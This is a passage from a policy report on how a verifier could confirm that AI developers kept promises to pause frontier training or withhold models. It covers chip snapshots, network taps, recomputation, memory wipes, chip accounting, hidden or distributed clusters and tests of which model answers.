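Hashes prevent a company from rewriting its logs later, but they don't show that the logs were accurate to begin with. To check their accuracy, the verifier has to compare the logs with what the computers did. Suppose the verifier knows where a data center is, and the company says it only runs finished models there. The most useful differences between training and inference are in the data that passes between chips and in what the chips hold in memory, so the verifier couldn't confirm the company's claim just by looking at the racks.

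### How training differs from inference

When a company trains a large model on thousands of chips, groups of chips work on different pieces of data. After each step, the groups have to combine their results into one update, which contains about one number for every weight in the model. During inference, each rack can hold its own copy of the model, so it can receive prompts and send back answers with little contact with other racks.

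Training sends far more data out of a rack than inference does. An update to a model with a trillion weights is about one terabyte at one byte per weight. A rack that produced a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send out only four megabytes a second. If a device capped the rack's traffic at 10 megabytes a second, inference could continue, but sending one update would take about 28 hours. The company could send only 36 updates in a 42-day pause, and a large training run needs thousands or even millions.

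During training, the weights in memory change at every step, and the chips also have to store the unfinished update and a record of earlier updates.

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so these differences separate it from permitted work much less clearly.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using the changing weights as a record of what each chip had done. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause it briefly, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, and store a hash of the copy where the company could not alter it. The company would keep the copies and a transcript of each training run that listed its data, settings and checkpoints.

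Inspectors would later pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the company would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to the hashed weights, and the verifier would check it by repeating parts of the run. Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a different training history that ended in the same millions of numbers. But he left open how best to detect a false transcript.

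One chip with an incriminating hash would be enough to prove a breach, so inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. If a company owned 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and each saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 770 inspections a year would, by Shavit's calculation, give a 90% chance of catching a breach of a 10²⁵-operation limit within 30 days of the end of the run. That figure applies to runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from early in a run would not show that the company later exceeded the limit. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

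The check would be simpler at a data center that only runs finished models, because every snapshot should match a model on the list the company filed as its baseline.

Shavit acknowledges gaps in the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of chips already in use might lack the security features it needs. Owners also use these chips for other work, such as climate modeling, and he knew of no straightforward way for the chip to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a finding would cover only the chips that the company allowed the verifier to monitor.

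### From counting chips to explaining mismatches

Later proposals rely less on the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines recording devices on the network with repeated calculations, an account of the data center's capacity, and memory wipes. The procedure below follows the same general plan.

Inspectors first count the chips, record their serial numbers, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections like these could begin immediately if the company let the inspectors in. These inspections show how much computation the data center could perform, but not what it was used for.

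The company then declares its jobs, stating which model and program each one used, on which chips and when. It gives the verifier hashes of these records as the work proceeds, before it knows which jobs the verifier will check.

Inspectors could compare the declarations with records from network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable or store hashes of it. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that inspectors could add taps to any AI data center, either at its connection to the outside world or on the cables inside. The internal cables matter most here because they carry the updates during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to record this traffic but does not address whether the recorded work was allowed.

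The next step is recomputation, which means redoing a sample of the recorded work. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which the verifier picks thousands of outputs a day. For each one, the company sends the original input, usually a single user's prompt, to a secure computer inside the data center. That computer repeats the calculation, and the verifier checks whether the result has the same hash. The company doesn't know which outputs the verifier will pick, so it can't prepare only the honest ones. The prompts and the model never have to leave the data center.

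Rerunning a computation can give a different answer even if nobody has cheated, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which researchers gave one of the Qwen models the same input 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the most likely next token, and got 80 different outputs. DiFR's method accounts for this variation by giving a trusted copy of the model the same random seed as the original, which leaves few valid choices for each token. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a compressed version of it with almost no errors.

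A developer could still hide a small amount of undeclared work if the verifier's results only approximately match the original outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that a verifier can exactly reproduce the outputs of two widely used inference programs, without slowing the servers down, if it has the right information about the original run.

A match shows that an output came from the declared model, but not what the chips did the rest of the time, so the verifier also has to account for their hours. Over 42 days, 100,000 chips provide about 101 million chip-hours. On the assumptions used earlier, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2.8 million of them. To show that too little time was left for such a run, the verifier has to account for more than 97% of the total, including the hours when the company says the chips were idle.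 At a data center with 10,000 chips, accounting for about 73% would be enough.

Finally, the verifier has to investigate any mismatches. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a check might fail because of cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the checking software, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks will deter much less if the company can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The paper proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

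If those tests showed that one honest repeat in 10,000 fails, a verifier who repeated 5,000 outputs a day would expect about 21 failures in 42 days. Those failures would be unremarkable if they were scattered across the building, but if 20 came from the same three racks, the verifier would be justified in opening those racks.

### Additional checks

Several other technologies could help account for the hours that recomputation leaves unexplained. The table shows how developed these technologies and the steps above were by late 2026.

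| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | How much work the site could do | What work it did | Ready to use |
| Network taps | What data passed between machines | Whether the work was allowed | Prototype |
| Recomputation | That sampled outputs came from the declared model | What else the chips did | Prototype |
| Bandwidth limits | That racks could not exchange updates quickly | Training methods that need less traffic | Proposed |
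| Memory wipes | That no unapproved model survived the wipe | Work between wipes | Early tests |
| Power readings | How busy the chips were, and roughly with what | Disguised work | Research tests |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and model a chip loaded | Whether somebody has broken the chip's security | On sale, but for ordinary security |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | What a chip did, and which chips it worked with | Chips without the device | Proposed |

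**Bandwidth limits** prevent training rather than detect it, so the verifier only has to confirm that the limit is in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges them feasible with minor changes to existing technology. They don't require the company to show anyone its code. They suit text services best, because a service that generates video has to send out far more data. Researchers are finding ways to train models across distant data centers with less communication, so a limit that makes training impractical in 2026 might only slow it in 2028. The verifier would therefore have to review the limit regularly.

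**Memory wipes.** Training builds up its results in memory, so erasing the memory destroys them. After a wipe, the company reloads only models from the approved list. The hard part is proving that it has erased everything. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes one solution. The company fills all its memory with numbers that the verifier can predict but that take a long time to calculate. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. If the company had kept a model in some of that space, it would have to recalculate the missing numbers and could not reply in time.

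The wipe is secure if *q* < γ, where *q* is the number of calculations (hashes) the machine can do before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number it would need to recover a missing value. Amodo's processor could do about 40,900 hashes in a thousandth of a second, so the firm required that recovering a value take at least 65,536. This makes the wipe slow, because the machine has to calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. Scaling up from tests on Nvidia H200 equipment, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, so a system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours. Writing to the disks in parallel or keeping them away from the chips might shorten this.

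*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that wipes every few minutes would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI sped up the research. But a wipe that takes 43 minutes can't be done that often. With one wipe a day, each tray would lose about 3% of its working time, but the company would have nearly a day between wipes.

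**Power readings.** Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, so a verifier could try to distinguish them by power use and other outward signs of activity, without exposing the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested the idea on nine chip models over five rounds, in which one side disguised its training and the other tried to recognize it. The resulting program identified training correctly 98.2% of the time across all workloads. On the most difficult unfamiliar workloads, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%, compared with 50% for random guessing if half of them were training.

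Even 98.2% accuracy would mean about 18 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, so the readings are better for choosing which jobs to recompute than for accusing a company. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* studies power patterns on a single chip, whereas a verifier would have to interpret the patterns of thousands of chips working together. The verifier could classify jobs more accurately if it briefly saw the company's code and learned what its permitted jobs look like.

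**Hardware attestation.** Some chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret key stored inside them. Companies already use this feature to protect customers' data in rented data centers. It would give a verifier the most direct evidence available that a chip had loaded an approved model and an inference program. But the party under inspection owns the chip and has unlimited time alone with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) lists repeated successful attacks on secure areas in Intel and AMD processors and cites a cheap attack on Nvidia's version. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that inspectors could find, so attestation would be more convincing if inspectors also examined a sample of the chips.

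### Verified runs as indirect evidence

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, as in Shavit's scheme, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

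Devices like these could also provide indirect evidence about forbidden training runs by certifying permitted ones. Shavit describes his scheme as proving that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. If every model a company releases traces back to a verified run, a large unverified run is less likely, because the company would have paid for a model it could not sell without explaining its origin. The verified runs also account for chip-hours that would otherwise need an explanation.

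This lowers suspicion more when cheating companies are likely to release the model. Suppose 80% of them would try to release it within a year and would fail to produce a certificate. If every release that year had a certificate, a 10% suspicion that a company had cheated would fall to about 2%. If only 20% would try to release it, and the rest would keep it for their own engineers, the suspicion would fall only to about 8%. The evidence also comes too late for a six-week pause, because a company might not release a model until months after training it.

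### Six layers and two prototypes

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are chip security features, network taps and sensors, and the other three rely on people. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a verifier with several could tolerate the failure of one.

Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they would require trust in the chip's supplier. Inspectors could add some versions of the taps and sensors to chips already in use. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones still need substantial research before they can withstand attempts to cheat. Among other things, researchers still need to develop a way to confirm from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and small clusters that both sides trust to repeat the work.

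Governments would need special verification hardware and a data center that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues estimate in the Oxford report on verification that a few years of serious effort could be enough to put these in place. A company that promises a six-week pause in December 2026 therefore cannot count on having them in time.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips.

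Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's plan to test a complete verification system for 18 months in a working research cluster, starting with two servers containing 16 H100 chips in total. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. A government-funded institute will try to defeat it, without showing Lucid the test plan in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. This independence is valuable because most figures for these technologies come from their developers. Lucid reports that Amodo's own survey of the field found that nobody had yet started such hostile testing for recomputation.

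Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%, but has not yet demonstrated this accuracy. In the data center with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10% error would come to about 10 million chip-hours over 42 days, enough for three forbidden runs of 10²⁵ operations. In a data center with 10,000 chips, it would come to about one million chip-hours, too few for even one such run. The same meter could therefore support a finding that no run of this size took place at the smaller site, but not at the larger one.

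Lucid says that its system is not good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid says the hardest parts are the number of devices and confirming that each one is installed correctly.

### Whether to verify permitted training as well

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about what these systems should verify first. The more modest goal is to show that a data center runs only inference. A more ambitious system would also verify permitted training, by confirming that each run used the agreed code and data and stayed within its limit.

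The main reason to start with inference is that it is easier to check. Each answer is a short calculation that a verifier can repeat with little computation and compare with the original. A training run is one long calculation in which every step depends on those before it, and repeating all of it would take as much computation as the run itself. One comment on the forum version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommends beginning with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds that imperfect measures could still be useful. If they took a year to install and developers needed another year to get around them, governments would have two years to build something better.

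*Notes on software based compute usage verification* questions whether software is needed to verify that chips are used only for inference. If the United States and China want some chips that can only run a known model, the author suggests putting them all in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together. The author thinks researchers should first look for a realistic problem that such a simple arrangement could not solve.

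A commercial data center probably poses such a problem. Its owner has to keep the model's weights secret from rivals, replaces the model every few months, and would not want a competitor's technician to load each server. The Greenland plan works better for a model that both governments already have.

A more serious weakness of inference-only checks is that few developers have promised to stop training altogether. Anthropic's pause allows smaller-scale research, and OpenAI continued smaller runs during its own pauses. Where some training is allowed, finding that training took place doesn't show that the developer broke its promise. The verifier also has to know which model the company trained and how much computing it used.

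A company could avoid most of this difficulty by separating training from inference. Under the checkable version of Anthropic's promise, registered runs could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, about what 14,000 chips could do in six weeks. If the company put 14,000 of its 100,000 chips in a separate building for training, the verifier could apply bandwidth limits and inference-only checks to the other 86,000. The number of chips in the training building would keep the total close to the limit. But the verifier would still have to examine the runs there, because those chips could perform either several permitted runs or one forbidden run at five times the per-model limit.

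## Showing that no computers were left off the list

A verifier could account for every chip-hour at a company's declared data centers and still miss a forbidden run, because the company could have trained the model on computers it never declared. Baker and colleagues treat this completeness problem as a separate task, in which the verifier has to establish that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, big enough for a violation. Better monitoring of known sites doesn't help. For example, the traffic-recording method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves undeclared computers "fully outside of the scope".

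The verifier can count chips or search for data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on counting chips, because few companies make advanced ones. A secret data center may be hard to find, and several small ones can work together as one.

### Balancing the account

The account for a country is a simple sum:

- Unexplained chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips located − chips lost or scrapped

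Suppose factory and customs records show that a country has made or imported one million AI chips and exported none. Inspectors find 950,000 in declared data centers, and the owners can document another 30,000 as lost or scrapped. That leaves 20,000 chips, or 2%, unexplained. They might be in a secret data center, or a clerk might have entered one shipment twice, or technicians might have thrown away dead chips without recording the serial numbers.

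Accounting for every chip in a country's production and import records doesn't prove compliance. If the records show 1,000,000 chips but could be 2% too low, the country might own 1,020,000 and be hiding 20,000 of them. The verifier should therefore report the possible error in the records as well as any gap between the records and the chips accounted for.

Serial numbers are more useful than totals because they show which chips are missing and who had them last. If an owner scraps chips in private, inspectors can't be sure the chips were destroyed, as with Iraq's anthrax. An agreement should therefore require owners to keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them.

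### What 20,000 chips could train

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s achieving 40% of that rate would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

The estimates for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5 below come from Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, though newer models have probably used more computation. The assumptions used earlier for Astra give 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's Mythos could plausibly have used that many, according to an informal estimate on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI*.

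| Training run | Operations | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 month |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | About 10²⁷ | 4 years |

The unexplained chips could therefore exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks, but they could not train a new frontier model during a six-week pause. If they were as fast as the chips assumed for Astra, each of these times would be 60% shorter, but the largest run would still take more than a year and a half.

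### How large the error is in practice

Public estimates are much less accurate than 2%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, leaving about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The sites Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

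Smuggling estimates show how wide the error can be when people hide chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. It combines an estimate based on chips that went missing from legitimate sales with another based on the Chinese black market. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

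According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The case is disputed, and nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 chips went.

An agreement could reduce these errors by giving inspectors access to sellers' records and tracking every new chip from the factory. Future chips could also confirm roughly where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. But a cheater who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer for it, and many chips already in use cannot run the check.

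### The size below which a search fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing below which a policy stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a verifier who distrusts a known data center can insist on cutting off its power but can't do this to a site it hasn't found. If tracking new chips works, however, the verifier only has to find the hidden chips that already existed when the agreement began.

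By one estimate, a search would find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was deliberately hiding them, but would be much less likely to find smaller ones. A hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 might be missed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

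In that analysis, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images recognized every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s may have the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Finding nothing in the images is therefore good evidence against an undisguised site with 20,000 chips, but almost no evidence against one with 1,000.

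Electricity records are a useful second check because a building that looks ordinary may use a lot of power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use 10 megawatts around the clock, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in a utility's records. Supplier records are better at ruling out a large purchase from a known seller than purchases of resold or smuggled chips. Records can also reveal restricted chips. In November 2026, Bloomberg found evidence in Chinese regulatory filings that a data center in China had restricted Nvidia chips, according to An ninh Thủ đô, a Vietnamese newspaper.

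A short-notice inspection that finds nothing clears only one site, and only for that day. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 nuclear inspections a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. If one of 1,325 data centers were breaking the rules, 18 random inspections would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Inspections become valuable when other evidence has narrowed the list to a few suspected sites.

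### Spreading a run over many small sites

A company could also try to avoid having a large site by distributing training across several smaller ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results, so they exchange far less data than if they combined updates after every step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that distributed training is harder to detect and shut down.

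Rahman tested whether such a run could evade a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. MIRI argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman simulated runs lasting up to two years in which every site stayed below the registration limit.

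| Size of the run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | About 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The right-hand column matters most for a promise about frontier models. Small sites can't hold a large model, so the company has to train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient, and averaging thousands of copies wastes more computing. Even at $3.8 billion, the model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run about the size of GPT-4's, though modern methods would make it better than GPT-4. Rahman concludes that distributed runs could match current frontier models, which seems too strong given his own figures. The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations,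 about 1/200 of the largest run in the table.

Rahman found a loophole in the registration rule, which counted only computing power. A site could have unusually large amounts of memory, and therefore hold a larger model, without having to register. MIRI has now added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that the limit forces a cheat to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and raises the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says the cost nearly doubles.

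The summary argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that at least one of the technicians who had to visit them would probably talk. An inspector who found one site might also find evidence that led to the others. This argument is convincing for a very large run. If each person who knew about the run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone would report it would be 99% with 500 people but only 18% with 20. A team of 20 could probably manage the 34 sites that Rahman's simulation requires for 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's treaty would therefore be much better at preventing secret frontier runs than at enforcing its own limit of 10²⁴.

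### Rented and foreign computers

Within its own territory, a government can order chip sellers, electricity companies and cloud providers to hand over records, and it can send investigators into a warehouse. A company that wants to know whether a rival has kept its promise can buy satellite images and read public filings, but it needs the rival's consent or a regulator's help to see anything more.

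Governments are also better at hiding computers than companies are. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private cheats but not against states, and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private cheats and moderately effective against states. A government has no right to search another country's territory without an agreement, so China could not simply accept the United States' assurance that American companies had no hidden chips.

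Even a complete list of the computers an AI developer owns could omit almost all of the computers it uses. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts with suppliers including Amazon, Google, start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners, and has considered deals for tiny amounts of computing power that could add up.

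Outsiders can only roughly estimate a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% range of 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, which is too wide to reveal a hidden cluster of 20,000. There is also plenty of computing power to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

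When a company rents computers, the cloud provider keeps its own contracts, invoices and usage data, which give the verifier a second set of records. The promise should therefore require the company to name all its providers and allow them to answer the verifier's questions. The verifier's government may lack authority over a provider abroad. For example, American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, so an account of the chips inside China would miss the rented ones.

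### The smallest run a verifier can rule out

The largest training run that a search could miss depends on how large the hidden cluster is and how long the promise lasts. The table uses the same 40% assumption as before.

| Largest cluster that could stay hidden | Over six weeks | Over 90 days | Over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
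| 100,000 H100s | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

A search for hidden sites can't confirm that a company stayed below 10²⁵ operations for six weeks, because about 6,900 H100s could reach that total in that time. It could confirm that the company did not complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 690,000 H100s over the same six weeks. Over a year, that run would need only about 79,000 H100s, which a determined cheat might be able to hide. A promise that covers a longer period is therefore harder to confirm with such a search, even though it gives inspectors more time.

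No such search can check promises about smaller activities. MIRI's treaty would also ban further training of an existing model if it used more than 10²³ operations, which about 70 H100s could perform in six weeks. A company's engineers might need even fewer H100s to use a finished model in secret. To check these promises, a verifier needs evidence from inside the company.

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so each new generation of runs is harder to hide than the last. But the efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds also make it easier, as time passes, to train a 2026-level model in secret. The next table shows how long it would be before hidden clusters of two sizes could match a 2026 run of 10²⁷ operations with six weeks of training.

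| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 100,000 H100s are enough | Until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 3 times | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 1 year |

Rahman uses the threefold rate for recent progress and assumes that a strict treaty would cut it to 1.5. The highest rate comes from a December 2025 MIRI post suggesting that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might be falling that fast. At the threefold rate, a search that could rule out such a run in December 2026 might be unable to by late 2028 if the company hid its computers well.

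## Checking that a model has not been released

Checking that a company has kept a promise not to release a model does not require a search for hidden computers. A verifier can usually detect a general release by watching the company's price lists and download pages.

Quieter kinds of release are harder to detect. A company could offer the withheld model under another name, give it to a few partners who have agreed to keep quiet, or sell a smaller model trained on its outputs. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI openly gave selected partners models or abilities that they kept from the public, so a promise not to release a model has to specify which outsiders' access counts as release.

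### One model under several names

In April 2025 OpenRouter, a website that gives programmers access to many companies' models, offered a free model called Quasar Alpha without naming its developer. The model was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched later that month. Before the launch, a verifier who searched OpenAI's price list for GPT-4.1 would have found nothing, although anyone could use the early version through OpenRouter.

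Anthropic's model names raise a similar difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos, and reports that Anthropic changed course after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading some requests. According to the more favorable of two accounts in Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, filters send certain high-risk questions to other models, while at least 95% of sessions run on the full model. A customer who asks for Fable 5 may therefore get an answer from another model.

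If Anthropic had promised to withhold Mythos, people could dispute whether Fable 5 broke that promise, because "Mythos" could mean a set of weights or a set of weights without filters. The drafter can avoid this dispute by identifying the withheld model by its checkpoint's fingerprint and extending the promise to every model the company makes by training it further.

### Testing which model answers

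Researchers have developed tests of model identity, mainly for customers who suspect that a seller has substituted a cheaper model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to a seller's interface and to a trusted copy of the model, and measure how similar the answers are. They combine three averages:

- Difference = similarity among the trusted answers + similarity among the seller's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

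If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set of answers but 0.52 between them, the difference is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.16. If both sets come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression of the model. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial interfaces advertised as serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave different answers from Meta's own weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two of the 11.

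*LLMmap*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, tries to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. With eight questions, it picked the right model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. DiFR can also recognize a substituted model, but only if the tester has a trusted copy of the original.

A verifier has no trusted copy of a model the company is withholding. However, when the company files its baseline, it could let the verifier give the model secret prompts and record the answers. The verifier could later give the same prompts to every model on sale and compare the answers. A close match would be strong evidence of a breach.

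A mismatch would be much weaker evidence of compliance. The tests work well for customers because they detect even small changes to a model, but this means a company can disguise a withheld model by training it slightly more, compressing it or giving it different hidden instructions. Tests of ability are harder to evade. If the withheld model solved 60 of 100 private problems, the company's best public model solved 20, and a supposedly minor update then solved 58, the verifier should ask for the update's training records. The company could make the update perform badly on purpose, but that would also make it less useful to customers.

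The company could also serve the withheld model only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests relying on text alone have trouble detecting sellers who mix models at random. If 1% of requests went to the withheld model, 300 test prompts would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, but the verifier would still have to pick out those few answers. If the company served the model only to certain customers' accounts, the verifier's prompts would never reach it.

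Evidence from the chips could help show whether a model has been released. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, Lucid's software can give outsiders a yes or no on whether a particular model is running. That would reveal secret routing without exposing customers' requests, but only on machines where the software is installed and secure.

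### Selling a smaller model trained on the withheld one

SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic trained a smaller model on the outputs of Claude 3.5 Opus. Customers who use a model trained this way get some of the abilities of the larger, unreleased model without having access to it.

Watermarking a withheld model's text can help detect whether other models were trained on it. A watermark slightly favors certain words in a pattern that a program can recognize. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that models trained on watermarked text pick up traces of the pattern. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, the chance of seeing such strong traces by accident was below 1 in 100,000. But a developer can turn off the watermark before generating training data for its own models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Fable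 5's safety filters also target distillation, but these filters are meant to stop outsiders from copying the model, and Anthropic could exempt its own researchers.

The verifier therefore has to examine the company's records of where its training data came from. A promise not to train on any data produced by the withheld model would be impractical for a company whose models already write much of its code. The promise could instead require the company to register each dataset the withheld model produced and each model trained on that data, so that a rival would at least know how much the withheld model had contributed to models on the market.

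### A scale of access

Restricted deployment, in which a developer gives a model only to chosen outside users, leaves a much larger gap in verification than disguised models do. The table lists types of access from the most selective commercial programs, through government and military use, to general release.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | How outsiders might find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
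| Selected security partners | Firms that look for flaws in important software | An announcement by the developer or a partner | Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026 |
| Enterprise preview | Organizations that pass the developer's vetting | Application forms, price lists, employees | GPT-6 Astra, for members of an access program, 3 September 2026 |
| Government | Public agencies | Purchasing records, official statements | GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, with the US government among the testers, announced on 1 September 2026 |
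| Defense and classified networks | Military and intelligence agencies | Possibly not at all | Claude Gov, announced in June 2025 |
| General release | The public or any paying customer | Signing up for an account | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |

Entries lower in the table generally have more users, but they aren't generally more visible to outsiders. For example, outsiders are more likely to learn of a preview for 100 businesses than of one copy on a military network.

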